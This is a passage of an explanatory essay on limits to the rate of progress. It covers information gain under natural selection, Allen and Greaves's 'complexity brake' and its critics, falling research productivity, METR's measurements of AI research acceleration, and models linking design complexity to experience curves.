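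If each couple has $N$ offspring, the measure can rise in the long run by at most about $\log_2(N/2)$ bits per generation, or a few bits for a typical species. All the traits under selection share this total, so a single trait usually gains a small fraction of a bit. Worden illustrates this with a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. No individual would get all 40 bits right by chance, so he divides the change into ten stages of four bits, each worth 2% in fitness. At each stage, one individual in 16 has the right four bits by chance, and the descendants of these individuals need about 130 generations to make up half the population. The ten stages take 1,300 generations, so the trait gains 0.03 bits per generation.

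In a 1995 paper, Worden concluded that the human brain differs from the chimpanzee brain by at most five kilobytes of genetic design information. Six million years is 400,000 generations of 15 years. If the brain gains a tenth of a bit in each, the total is also five kilobytes (40,000 bits). In 2022 Worden applied the same rate to the whole history of animal brains, about 100 million generations, and obtained 10 million bits, or 1.25 million bytes. This is far less than Kurzweil's figure of 50 million bytes for the compressed genome.

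The raw difference between the genomes is much larger than five kilobytes. They are 99% similar, according to UCSF's *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains* (2025). If one letter in a hundred differs, listing the changed letters and their positions takes about ten bits per change, or 40 million bytes in all. If Worden is right, nearly all of these changes are accidents or have nothing to do with the brain's design.

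He infers that human brains have more circuits than other primate brains but few new kinds of circuit, and that language must have used abilities primates already had. Some recent genetic research is consistent with this. In November 2026 Neuroscience News reported on a DNA switch, found only in primates, that acts on a gene other animals share and boosts the stem cells that build the cortex. Chimpanzees are primates too, so the switch may not explain what is special about humans, but it shows that evolution can enlarge the cortex without new genes.

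Worden also uses the limit against a theory by Johan Bolhuis, Noam Chomsky and colleagues, in which the key to grammar appeared in a single event less than 200,000 years ago. He supposes that the event required 24 bits and that about 10,000 people were breeding at the time, which makes the odds about 1 in 2,000. This objection is weak because, if those are the odds for one generation, the population had thousands of generations in which to succeed.

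### Yudkowsky's 25 million bytes

Yudkowsky tried to calculate how much information selection can protect from copying errors. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful. A very harmful one kills its first carrier, while a slightly harmful one may spread to thousands of people before it kills anybody. Either way, removing one mutation takes one death on average. If half of each generation dies without breeding, there is one death for each survivor, enough to remove one new mutation per surviving genome. Mammals miscopy about one DNA letter in $10^8$ per generation, so selection could maintain about $10^8$ meaningful letters, which hold 25 million bytes at two bits each. The rest of the genome's 800 million bytes would have to be junk.

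Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to test this, but the limit did not appear. The program gave each couple four children and kept the fitter half of the population. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, rewrote it and found that the amount of information selection could maintain scaled as the inverse square of the mutation rate. Halving the mutation rate would then quadruple that amount, whereas Yudkowsky's argument implied that it would only double it.

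The correction, as summarised on LessWrong, is that one death can remove many mutations. If people carry an average of 10,000 harmful mutations each, then with random mating the number varies by about $\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 100, from person to person. If the half with more mutations dies, the average falls by roughly 80, so each death removes far more than one mutation.

The inverse square follows from this. Let $G$ be the number of meaningful letters and $\mu$ the error rate, so that each genome acquires $\mu G$ new mutations per generation. If a fixed fraction $f$ of the letters is in a harmful state, selection removes about $\sqrt{fG}$. The two balance when

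$$\mu G = \sqrt{fG}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad G = \frac{f}{\mu^2}$$

With $f$ at 1% and $\mu$ at $10^{-8}$, $G$ is $10^{14}$, about 30,000 times the length of the human genome. Real selection is much less precise, because deaths also depend on luck. But the calculation removed the basis for the figure of 25 million bytes, which Yudkowsky advised readers not to cite. He still thought evolution has some speed limit, because biologists had reached that view in other ways and species don't visibly gain thousands of bits per generation.

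Scott Aaronson raised a different objection in the comments. Suppose many of a program's bits are set at random and the programmer can correct only $K$ of them. The programmer has chosen only those $K$ bits, but every other bit may also affect how the program runs. We therefore cannot work out how much of the genome is junk just from the number of bits selection has chosen.

Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, model a genome of five million letters that starts out random. Mutations change one letter at a time, and selection keeps the improvements until no single change would help. If every letter acts independently, about three quarters of them change and the population reaches the best possible genome. If the effect of each letter depends on all the others, evolution gets stuck after about 17 improvements. Changing any single letter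 would then do harm, so all five million look as if selection had chosen them, though nearly all are still random.

This makes it hard to measure the information in a real genome. Changes to at least 7% of the human genome tend to reduce fitness. Counting two bits per letter there gives 49 million bytes, about twice Yudkowsky's bound, but Peck and Waxman consider this method unreliable.

### Faster evolution through sex

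David MacKay, a physicist and information theorist, had calculated a much higher rate in 1999. In his model, a genome has $G$ positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and the less fit half dies. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains about one bit per generation. If parents also recombine their genes, it gains about $\sqrt{G}$ bits per generation, which is about 10,000 for a genome of $10^8$ bits.

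The square root arises for the same reason as in the correction to Yudkowsky's bound. In a random population, the number of good positions varies between individuals by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{G}$, and removing the lower half raises the average by a similar amount. Mating then combines the survivors' genes in new ways, which gives selection more variation to act on. Without recombination, two good variants that arise in different families have to compete, because no descendant can inherit both.

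In the 2022 postscript, Worden replies to MacKay. He accepts that his own proof was not rigorous and that both results depend on the choice of model, but he calls MacKay's model absurd. He first objects that MacKay counts good positions without defining how much information they express in the phenotype. This is easy to repair by assuming that each position controls a separate visible trait, such as blue or brown eyes. Each position that goes from an even mixture of good and bad to all good then adds one bit by Worden's own measure.

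His main complaint is that fitness is more like a product than a sum, because one missing part can reduce it to zero. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if one enzyme is missing, and an eye or a brain needs many parts that fit together. This is a good reason to doubt the model for proteins and organs that work only when complete. But a product of small improvements behaves much like a sum, since its logarithm is a sum. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) simulated 10,000 genes that each multiplied fitness by a small factor. Populations that recombined their genes maintained more information for the same amount of selection than those that did not.

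Worden also sees no way for recombination to help a fitter variant take over a population, but recombination can let several variants take over at once. In his example of the sense organ, each of the ten stages starts only after the previous one has finished. If the stages were independent improvements, all ten could spread together, and the change might take 130 generations instead of 1,300.

Hledík and colleagues proved a limit that holds with or without recombination. They measure information by how far selection shifts the odds of evolution's possible outcomes away from what chance alone would produce. If $\Delta D$ is the information gained in a generation, then

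$$\Delta D \le kNC$$

Here $N$ is the population size, and $k$ is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. $C$ is the cost of selection, which measures in bits how unequally individuals reproduce. If half the population leaves no offspring and the rest reproduce equally, $C$ is one bit. Kimura and Worden had in effect put the limit at $C$. That is correct when selection drives a variant through the population quickly, but weak selection on many genes can gain up to $N$ times as much information for the same $C$. This is because a rare variant sometimes spreads by luck, and even a slight advantage improves its odds.

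In their example for humans, $N$ is 10,000 and $C$ is 0.03 bits, so the limit is 600 bits per generation. Over the 400,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees, that allows 30 million bytes. This is 6,000 times Worden's figure and nearly the size of the full list of differences between the two genomes. Hledík and colleagues doubt that selection has ever added information to the human genome this fast, because strong selection is inefficient and changing conditions can undo earlier gains. Worden's five kilobytes might still be about right, but it is an estimate that depends on how genes interact, not a proven maximum.

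### Few bits and many trials

Before Yudkowsky gave up his bound, he used it to draw a conclusion about intelligence. Replying to Aaronson, he agreed that a brain gains complexity as it learns, but held that its core learning algorithms must fit in 25 million bytes. In *Information theory and FOOM* ("FOOM" is slang for an AI that improves explosively), PhilGoetz (2009) argues that 51% of the information in human DNA could build at best a bacterium, while 95–99% would be enough for a chimpanzee. The last few per cent therefore produced most of the intelligence. Human science seems to work the other way round, since each discovery takes more money, data and people than it used to. If a machine could draw knowledge from information as productively as evolution drew intelligence from genes, it could make vastly more discoveries from what people already know.

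PhilGoetz assumed that genetic information $i$ grows as the logarithm of time while intelligence grows exponentially with time, so that intelligence is proportional to $e^{e^i}$. PhilGoetz calls such assumptions "irresponsible" and names the step from genes to knowledge as the essay's weak point. The earlier step from genetic information to intelligence is also weak, because the latest information may have a large effect only in combination with what came before, and adding more may not help further. Similarly, the last digit of a phone number completes the call only if the others have been dialled, and an eleventh digit would not improve the connection. One commenter added that differences in intelligence among people seem to come from hundreds or thousands of variants with tiny effects, which looks more like diminishing returns.

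Even if the human brain needed only five kilobytes of new design, those bytes describe changes to an ape's brain, so engineers without an ape's brain to modify would need a description of that as well. The few selected bits may not fully describe the changes either, because, as Aaronson pointed out, the design may also rely on random bits that selection did not affect.

Finding those five kilobytes also took many trials. With about 10,000 people breeding in each of 400,000 generations, selection acted on at least four billion lives, or 100,000 for every bit. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, shows that in a simple model of selection a population must lose about $N$ variants to gain $\log N$ of information, so gaining 20 bits means losing about a million variants. He adds that learning can avoid this loss, because an animal that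 learns discards wrong guesses instead of dying from them. Engineers can also discard wrong guesses, and the number of trials they need depends on how much they learn from each one. A lock with 20 two-way switches may take a million tries if nothing happens until it opens, but 20 are enough if each switch clicks when it is in the right position.

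## The complexity brake

Engineers can learn from each wrong guess, but they may learn more slowly as their subject gets more complicated. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves called this the "complexity brake" in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an October 2011 essay in MIT Technology Review. They were answering Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045. They thought a singularity might happen one day, but that the complexity brake would delay it for a very long time.

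### From the brain to a date

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) sets out the essay's reasoning as numbered premises. In a shorter form, the main argument is:

1. Human-level AI needs better software as well as faster computers.
2. To write that software, people first need a deep scientific understanding of human cognition.
3. Each advance in understanding the brain exposes more that needs explaining, so progress slows.
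4. Understanding the brain well enough by 2045 would instead take a massive acceleration.
5. A singularity by 2045 is therefore unlikely.

The need for better software is hard to dispute, since running today's program a thousand times faster only gives the same answers sooner. The complexity brake is the claim that natural systems get harder to understand the deeper scientists go into them. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, Allen and Greaves write that "we require more and more specialized knowledge to characterize them". They say that a computer has billions of identical transistors, whereas evolution and the environment have refined each of the brain's neural circuits individually, and every closer look reveals more variation. Kling thinks the same brake has slowed cancer research and macroeconomics.

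In extracts on the website *Existential risk from AI*, Allen and Greaves also describe slow laboratory work interrupted by unpredictable insights, some of which make scientists rethink what they had considered settled. One of their examples is neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to rewire itself.

They also considered two ways around the need for understanding. The first is to copy a brain without knowing how it works. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their reply that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, because one must also know how the parts work together. The second is to build something equivalent to a brain from scratch. They thought AI research was far from doing this and was subject to the same brake.

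### Replies from Kurzweil and Cannon

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week later, in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen seems not to have read his book. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints much of the rest of his reply. Allen and Greaves had objected that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. Kurzweil compares it to the laws of thermodynamics, which predict the behaviour of a gas precisely even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. He says individual research projects are likewise unpredictable, but the overall trend is not. The comparison is loose, because a gas has an enormous number of molecules and physicists can repeat their experiments on it, whereas the history of computing has happened only once.

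Kurzweil repeats his point that the genome is too small to specify each brain circuit separately, so the connections must be highly redundant. If so, much of the variation that Allen and Greaves describe may be random detail. Cataloguing it would be like recording the position of every molecule in a gas, because the variation would add little to the brain's effective complexity.

He also says Allen and Greaves misunderstood his plan, which was to borrow methods from the brain's modules, not to simulate a whole brain without understanding what it does. He adds in passing that much of AI had already progressed "without significant insight" into how the brain does similar things. This remark weakens their argument more than the point about redundancy does, because it suggests AI researchers might never need a theory of the brain.

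Lincoln Cannon had made that objection directly the day after the essay appeared. *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) argues that people can model systems they don't understand. Brain scanners were improving exponentially, he wrote, so a sufficiently detailed scan could eventually run on a computer and think, even if nobody knew how it did so. Allen and Greaves had said that a scan would have to capture how the brain works over time as well as its structure. Cannon replied that functional MRI was already advancing in that direction.

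Functional MRI measures changes in blood flow across blocks of tissue containing many thousands of neurons, so it can't record what single neurons do. No one has yet built a working copy of a human brain from a scan. Cannon was still right that people can build an intelligent system without first understanding intelligence, though they did it with machine learning rather than scanning.

### A brake with no unit

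Allen and Greaves never specify a measure of complexity or say how fast it rises. AI Impacts similarly objects that, without comparable measures of progress, slow progress towards a distant goal doesn't show that researchers will miss a particular date.

The essay also conflates the complexity of the brain, which has many different parts, with the complexity of the theories scientists use to explain it. Research can simplify a theory without changing the object it explains. A commenter on Kling's post cited Isaac Newton, who simplified a world that had seemed hopelessly complex. Another replied that Newton revealed complexity nobody had known about. Both can be right, because a simple theory can raise many new questions.

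Suppose researchers start with 100 questions about the brain and each answer raises $r$ new questions on average. The total number they have to answer is

$$100(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{100}{1-r}$$

if $r$ is less than one. With $r$ at 0.5 the total is 200, and with $r$ at 0.9 it is 1,000. If $r$ is one or more, the list never gets shorter until the brain runs out of things to explain. Allen and Greaves accept that it eventually will. In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they call the brain "a finite set of neurons" and expect the increase in complexity to end one day. The expected date depends on $r$ and on how many questions researchers can answer in a year, and the essay estimates neither.

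In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh makes a more general version of the complexity brake argument. He argues that even if AI systems improve exponentially, the problems they must solve to become more intelligent may get harder even faster. Comparing the two rates requires a common unit. Walsh also points out that exponential growth in intelligence is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so even the claim that progress is accelerating depends on the scale.

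### Researchers per doubling

Economists have measured something close to the brake by counting how many researchers an advance takes. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from the identity

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by the same factor. Over some 21 doublings, each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the one before.

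The choice of unit matters here too. Bloom and colleagues count every doubling as the same amount of progress, but doubling a chip of 2,000 transistors adds 2,000, while doubling a chip of two billion adds two billion. Measured by transistors added per researcher, productivity rose more than a hundred-thousandfold over the same period. Economists naturally use percentage growth because they measure economic growth that way, but it isn't obviously the right measure for predicting when a machine will be able to do a particular job.

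In *Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation* (2010), Deborah Strumsky, José Lobo and Joseph Tainter measured innovation by patents instead. Tainter, an anthropologist, had argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex and get less and less in return. The three found that patents per inventor in the United States fell by more than a fifth between 1974 and 2005, while the average size of the team behind a patent grew by nearly half. Larger teams automatically lower the number of patents per inventor, but a patent from five specialists may be worth more than one from a lone inventor. The total number of US patents also rose, from about 76,000 in 1974 to about 144,000 in 2005.

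In both cases each researcher achieved less by the chosen measure, but total output did not fall, because there were more researchers. For the whole US economy, the increase in researchers was not enough to offset the decline in productivity. Bloom and colleagues estimate that since the 1930s research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, so growth has slowed by over 40%. Lower productivity per researcher slows total progress only if the number of researchers grows too slowly to compensate.

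That condition is especially important if AI systems do the research. In Solomonoff's example, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, for a total of four years. If each doubling took 14% more research than the last, as with chips, it would take 57% as long instead of 50%, and the total would be

$$\frac{2}{1-0.57} \approx 4.7 \text{ years}$$

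A brake as strong as the one on Moore's law would delay the singularity in Solomonoff's example by about eight months. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy implies a much stronger brake, with each doubling of productivity taking eight or nine times as much research as the one before. At that rate, the second doubling in Solomonoff's example would take more than eight years instead of one, and progress would keep slowing. Progress slows in this example only if each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the one before. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam concludes that progress would slow because he assumes that designing a mind gets disproportionately harder as the mind's intelligence increases.

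Solomonoff's example includes only thinking speed. Real researchers also wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make chips, and these delays could slow progress even if ideas were no harder to find.

### Software without a theory of the brain

Developers have since built the kind of software that Allen and Greaves thought would require a theory of cognition. To make a language model, they train a large neural network to predict text, then reward it for successful attempts at tasks such as programming. The artificial neuron is loosely based on biology, but the idea dates from the 1940s. Nobody had to work out how people reason before training a network to write programs, and researchers still can't explain in detail how the trained networks do it.

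METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their progress by how long the same work takes people. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model that succeeds at half of the tasks that take an expert five hours has a time horizon of five hours, however quickly it finishes them.

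The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

These estimates are rough, because few tasks are that long and METR often has to guess how long people would need for them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the low end of that interval is several times the March 2025 figure. In January Cotra had forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, and by March she thought that was much too low. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her original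 forecast, although the new tasks make a direct comparison difficult.

The premise that such software needs a prior understanding of human cognition has therefore failed, at least for programming. A defender of Allen and Greaves could reply that programming is only part of human intelligence, and METR's results give this reply some support. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by reward works less well when nobody can quickly check an answer, as when a scientist chooses a research direction. But it doesn't follow that solving this feedback problem requires a theory of the brain. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also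 improving on tasks that are hard to score.

### Has AI research slowed down?

Research may still get harder with each advance, even if AI developers can do without brain science. AI laboratories are a good place to look for this, since their models now do much of the programming. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reported no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's own AI progress. The laboratory's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and Google DeepMind attributed the new Argon model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. AI wrote over 75% of the laboratory's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

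A month later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account to the Financial Times. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities and faster releases. He used the term for AI systems that help researchers design, train and debug their successors. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

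The two accounts may be partly compatible. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, most of them after the report, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. Google's parent, Alphabet, planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, so faster progress could come from computing power as well as AI researchers. For the period up to October, an index of capabilities is better evidence than a general statement in an interview.

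Steady progress despite so much AI-written code could mean that ideas are getting harder to find, as in the chip industry. It could also mean that programming was never the main bottleneck. If writing code takes 30% of a project's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the project still takes 70% as long as before. Human review and waiting for experiments could take up much of the time saved.

Evidence from Anthropic points to faster progress. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research there. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises the main finding, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration, and saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders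 can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" the evaluators had found most informative.

Tom Davidson divides the process by which AI could accelerate its own development into three steps. Better models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better models. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the first step has proved much stronger than he expected. He also suspects that some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, thanks to advances in training by reward. Progress getting easier is the opposite of a complexity brake, although it may not last. He still thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress later.

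Research productivity can keep falling even while total progress speeds up. If AI gave a laboratory the equivalent of four times as many researchers and progress only doubled, output per researcher, counting the AI ones, would have halved. Allen and Greaves may therefore still be right that each advance is harder than the last, both in brain science and in AI. They assumed this would slow progress as a whole, but a laboratory can run more copies of a trained model as soon as it has the computing power, whereas a new neuroscientist takes decades to raise and educate.

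## How the design of a technology affects its rate of improvement

Researchers who study manufacturing have a more specific version of the complexity brake, in which a technology gets cheaper slowly if changing one part forces engineers to change many others. This version includes a formula for the rate of improvement, which researchers can compare with decades of price records.

### The experience curve

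In 1936 the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by the same fraction each time cumulative production doubled. Economists have since found similar patterns in the cost of many other products. If $y$ is the number of units ever made, the experience curve gives the cost of the latest one as

$$c(y) \propto y^{-\alpha}$$

so each doubling of $y$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-\alpha}$. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give 0.8 as a typical value, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.32. The 200th unit then costs 80% as much as the 100th, and the 400th costs 64% as much. Economists call the 20% saving per doubling the learning rate.

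Learning rates vary widely. *Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies* (Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan, 2020) reports rates for 41 energy technologies, ranging from −2% for pumped hydroelectric storage to 39% for central air conditioners, with solar panels at 23%. A successful energy technology may grow from one megawatt of installed capacity to a million, which takes about 20 doublings. If two technologies start at the same cost, then after 20 doublings one with a learning rate of 4% costs 38 times as much as one with a rate of 20%.

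The yearly fall in cost also depends on how fast cumulative production grows. With a learning rate of 20%, costs fall by about 8% a year if cumulative production grows by 30% a year, but by only 1.6% if it grows by 5%. If production grows at a steady percentage rate, the experience curve gives an exponential fall in cost over time, as Moore's law does. Cost data from such a period can't show whether the product became cheaper because of production or because of something else over the same years, such as scientific progress. Military production in the Second World War offers a better test. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites an analysis of this production by Lafond and colleagues, in which experience and a separate time trend contributed about equally to the fall in costs.

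### A model of trial and error

The experience curve doesn't explain why costs follow a power of production or why $\alpha$ differs between products. John Muth derived a power law for a technology with a single component, and Philip Auerswald and colleagues simulated technologies with many interacting components. McNerney and colleagues later simplified Auerswald's model enough to calculate $\alpha$.

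They treat a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost. A component can be a physical part or a step in an industrial process, such as moving a box across a room. A factory might replace the forklift that does this with a conveyor belt, which could also change the cost of the steps before and after. A table called a design structure matrix records which components each component affects. Every attempt at innovation then has four steps:

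1. Pick a component at random.
2. Look up which other components it affects.
3. Draw new costs at random for the chosen component and all of those.
4. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, keep them. Otherwise, keep the old ones.

Suppose a component's cost can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. If a component currently costs 0.1 and affects nothing else, a new version has a 10% chance of being cheaper. If changing it also changes one other component that costs 0.1, the two new costs must add up to less than 0.2, which happens about once in 50 attempts. If four components that cost 0.1 each change together, their new costs must add up to less than 0.4, which happens about once in 940 attempts.

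Improvements also become rarer as costs fall. Halving all the costs halves the chance of success for the single component, but divides it by four for the pair and by sixteen for the group of four. In general, if each component affects $d$ components, counting itself, the chance of success is proportional to $c^{\gamma d}$, where $c$ is the current cost. The number $\gamma$ describes how hard it is to improve a single component, and it equals 1 when every cost is equally likely. A successful attempt removes a roughly constant fraction of the cost, so the average change per attempt is

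$$\frac{dc}{dt} = -Kc^{\gamma d+1}$$

where $t$ counts attempts and $K$ is a constant. After many attempts, the solution approaches

$$c \propto t^{-1/(\gamma d)}$$

This is an experience curve with $\alpha = 1/(\gamma d)$ if the number of attempts grows in proportion to production. When components differ in how many others they affect, McNerney and colleagues replace $d$ with the design complexity, $d^*$. The table applies the formula with $\gamma = 1$.

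| Design complexity $d^*$ | Fall in cost with twice as many attempts | Fall in cost with ten times as many | Increase in attempts needed to cut cost by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 10-fold |
| 2 | 29% | 68% | 100-fold |
| 3 | 21% | 54% | 1,000-fold |
| 4 | 16% | 44% | 10,000-fold |

The total number of components doesn't appear in the power law's exponent. Adding components only delays the point at which cost starts to follow the power law. A chip with billions of transistors could therefore improve faster than a pump with twenty parts, if each change to the chip affects fewer other components. Structural complexity rises with the number of parts, so a prediction based on it would have the pump improving faster.

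The model assumes that inventors guess blindly. They learn nothing from failed attempts, and each new cost is independent of the current design. McNerney and colleagues accept that an intelligent designer should do better. The model also keeps the dependencies between parts fixed, although real engineers often improve a product by changing them.

### Bottlenecks and modular design

A component that affects many others doesn't necessarily hold a technology back. Suppose that changing an engine's casing affects three other parts, so engineers who start with the casing have to lower the cost of four parts together. If changing a bracket affects only the bracket and the casing, they can make the casing cheaper more easily by changing the bracket. The casing's cost then falls as if $d$ were 2.

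The design complexity of the whole technology depends on the component whose easiest route to improvement is the hardest:

$$d^* = \max_i \, \min_j \, d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the number of components that a change to component $j$ affects. The minimum covers every $j$ that affects component $i$, including $i$ itself. The component with the highest minimum is a bottleneck. Its cost falls most slowly, so it gradually makes up most of the total cost.

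A product's early experience curve can be a poor predictor of its later one. Suppose half of a product's cost comes from components that improve with $d = 1$ and half from an independent group with $d = 4$. The first tenfold increase in attempts cuts the total cost by 67%, the second by 51% and the third by 45%. If someone expected the first fall to repeat twice, the actual cost would be about two and a half times their forecast.

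A single bottleneck also makes progress erratic. McNerney and colleagues simulated designs with seven components 50,000 times each. When four components were tied as the slowest, total cost fell fairly steadily, because a delay in one tended to coincide with progress in another. When one component was much slower than the rest, long periods without progress alternated with large drops in cost. Even if engineers knew $d^*$ exactly, they couldn't predict when the next drop would come.

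Modular design keeps a change in one component from forcing changes in others. For example, a standard socket lets a manufacturer redesign a keyboard without changing the computer. If standard connections reduced $d^*$ from 4 to 2, ten times as many attempts would cut cost by 68% instead of 44%. Trancik told MIT News that engineers might one day "design for rapid innovation" in this way. The innovation economist Koen Frenken concluded that companies and governments should also spend research money on simplifying existing technologies.

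Physics limits how far designers can divide a technology into independent modules. *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) summarises a comparison by the engineer Daniel Whitney between computer chips and machines that handle a lot of power. Chips process information at very low power, so designers can isolate components electrically. In power machinery, designers have to match connected components closely to transfer energy efficiently, and high power causes side effects such as heat. Limits on weight and size also encourage designers to give one part several jobs. A completely modular aircraft might be easier to improve but too heavy to be useful.

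### Testing the model

With $\gamma d^* = 3$, each doubling of attempts multiplies cost by 0.79, very close to the typical value of 0.8. This is weak evidence for the model, because nobody measured $\gamma$ or $d^*$ first, and some value of their product will match any experience curve that slopes downward. The model cannot produce a curve that slopes upward, since its inventors reject every change that raises the cost. Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, report negative learning rates, meaning costs that rose with experience, for nuclear power and for equipment that removes sulphur from flue gas. The model leaves out safety rules, the price of materials and other factors that can make a technology more expensive whatever its design.

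McNerney and colleagues proposed a better test: calculate $d^*$ from the design matrices of many technologies and compare it with their measured $\alpha$. This would require assuming that $\gamma$ is about the same for all the technologies, or that the differences average out. But design matrices are scarce, and when Basnet and Magee looked for them, they found only one for a technology whose improvement rate was known.

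Basnet and Magee used patents to estimate how much a technology's parts interfere with one another. A patent usually describes problems with earlier designs, and some of these come from such interference. One patent, for example, explains that a capacitor needs a tight seal because leaking liquid could damage nearby components. Basnet and Magee read 60 patents to find words that tend to signal such problems, and chose six: "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "fail", "disadvantage" and "overcome". They then counted these words in the 100 most-cited patents for each of 27 technologies, whose performance had improved by 3% to 65% a year.

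Technologies with fewer of these words did tend to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and one divided by the word count was 0.56, so the word count accounts for about 31% of the variation. In 20 random selections of 14 technologies, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. This range shows that no single technology produced the result, but the selections overlap too heavily to count as 20 separate tests.

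It is less clear that the words measure design complexity. Aircraft had the highest count, as one would expect, but CT scanners and MRI machines were among the lowest. Basnet and Magee use an MRI machine as an example of a product so complex that a design matrix would be very expensive to make. Patent lawyers in older mechanical industries may also write more about failures and disadvantages than those in electronics. If they do, and electronics improves faster for some other reason, the same correlation would appear.

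Magee's group later found a better predictor of improvement rates in how central a technology's patents are in the network of patent citations. In work on 30 technologies with known rates, this was by far the most accurate of several patent-based measures. Singh and colleagues then used it to estimate rates for 1,757 technologies, which together cover 97% of US patents. The estimates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for a type of network software, and most of the fastest-improving technologies are software. Centrality may reflect a technology's access to ideas from many other fields, whereas design complexity concerns how hard those ideas are to use.

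### Small technologies and large ones

Since 2020, researchers have mostly tested the related claim that small, mass-produced technologies have higher learning rates than large ones. Wilson and colleagues found that unit size explained about a third of the variation in learning rates among energy technologies. Among technologies that people use directly, such as appliances and vehicles, cheaper units also had far fewer parts. But in the model of McNerney and colleagues, the number of parts doesn't affect the long-run exponent. Small technologies may have higher learning rates just because manufacturers make so many units and can try a new version each time.

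Sweerts and colleagues found a weaker relationship. Each tenfold reduction in unit size was associated with a learning rate 1.5 percentage points higher, and unit size explained 22% of the variation in learning rates. They caution that the published rates come from different methods and that the technologies are at different stages of maturity.

Large units can have advantages too. Pratama, Gidden and colleagues (2025), in *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology*, separated the effect of building more units from the effect of building bigger ones. For offshore wind, costs rose with the number of turbines but fell substantially as turbines got larger. An ordinary experience curve combines the two effects in one exponent. If much of a fall in cost comes from size, $\alpha$ does not cleanly measure how easily inventors can improve the parts.

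Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, sort technologies by how complex the design is and how much each installation has to be adapted to local conditions. Solar panels are simple and standardised, while nuclear plants are complex and have to satisfy different regulations in different countries. This classification fits the history of the two technologies, but that history was already known, so the fit is not an independent test. Malhotra and Schmidt call for a systematic and replicable way to place technologies on the two scales.

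### Measuring a design

To make a design matrix, a researcher usually interviews many of the engineers who developed the product. According to Basnet and Magee, this is expensive, and the result depends heavily on who conducts the interviews and what the engineers remember. For a product from thirty years ago, such interviews may be impossible.

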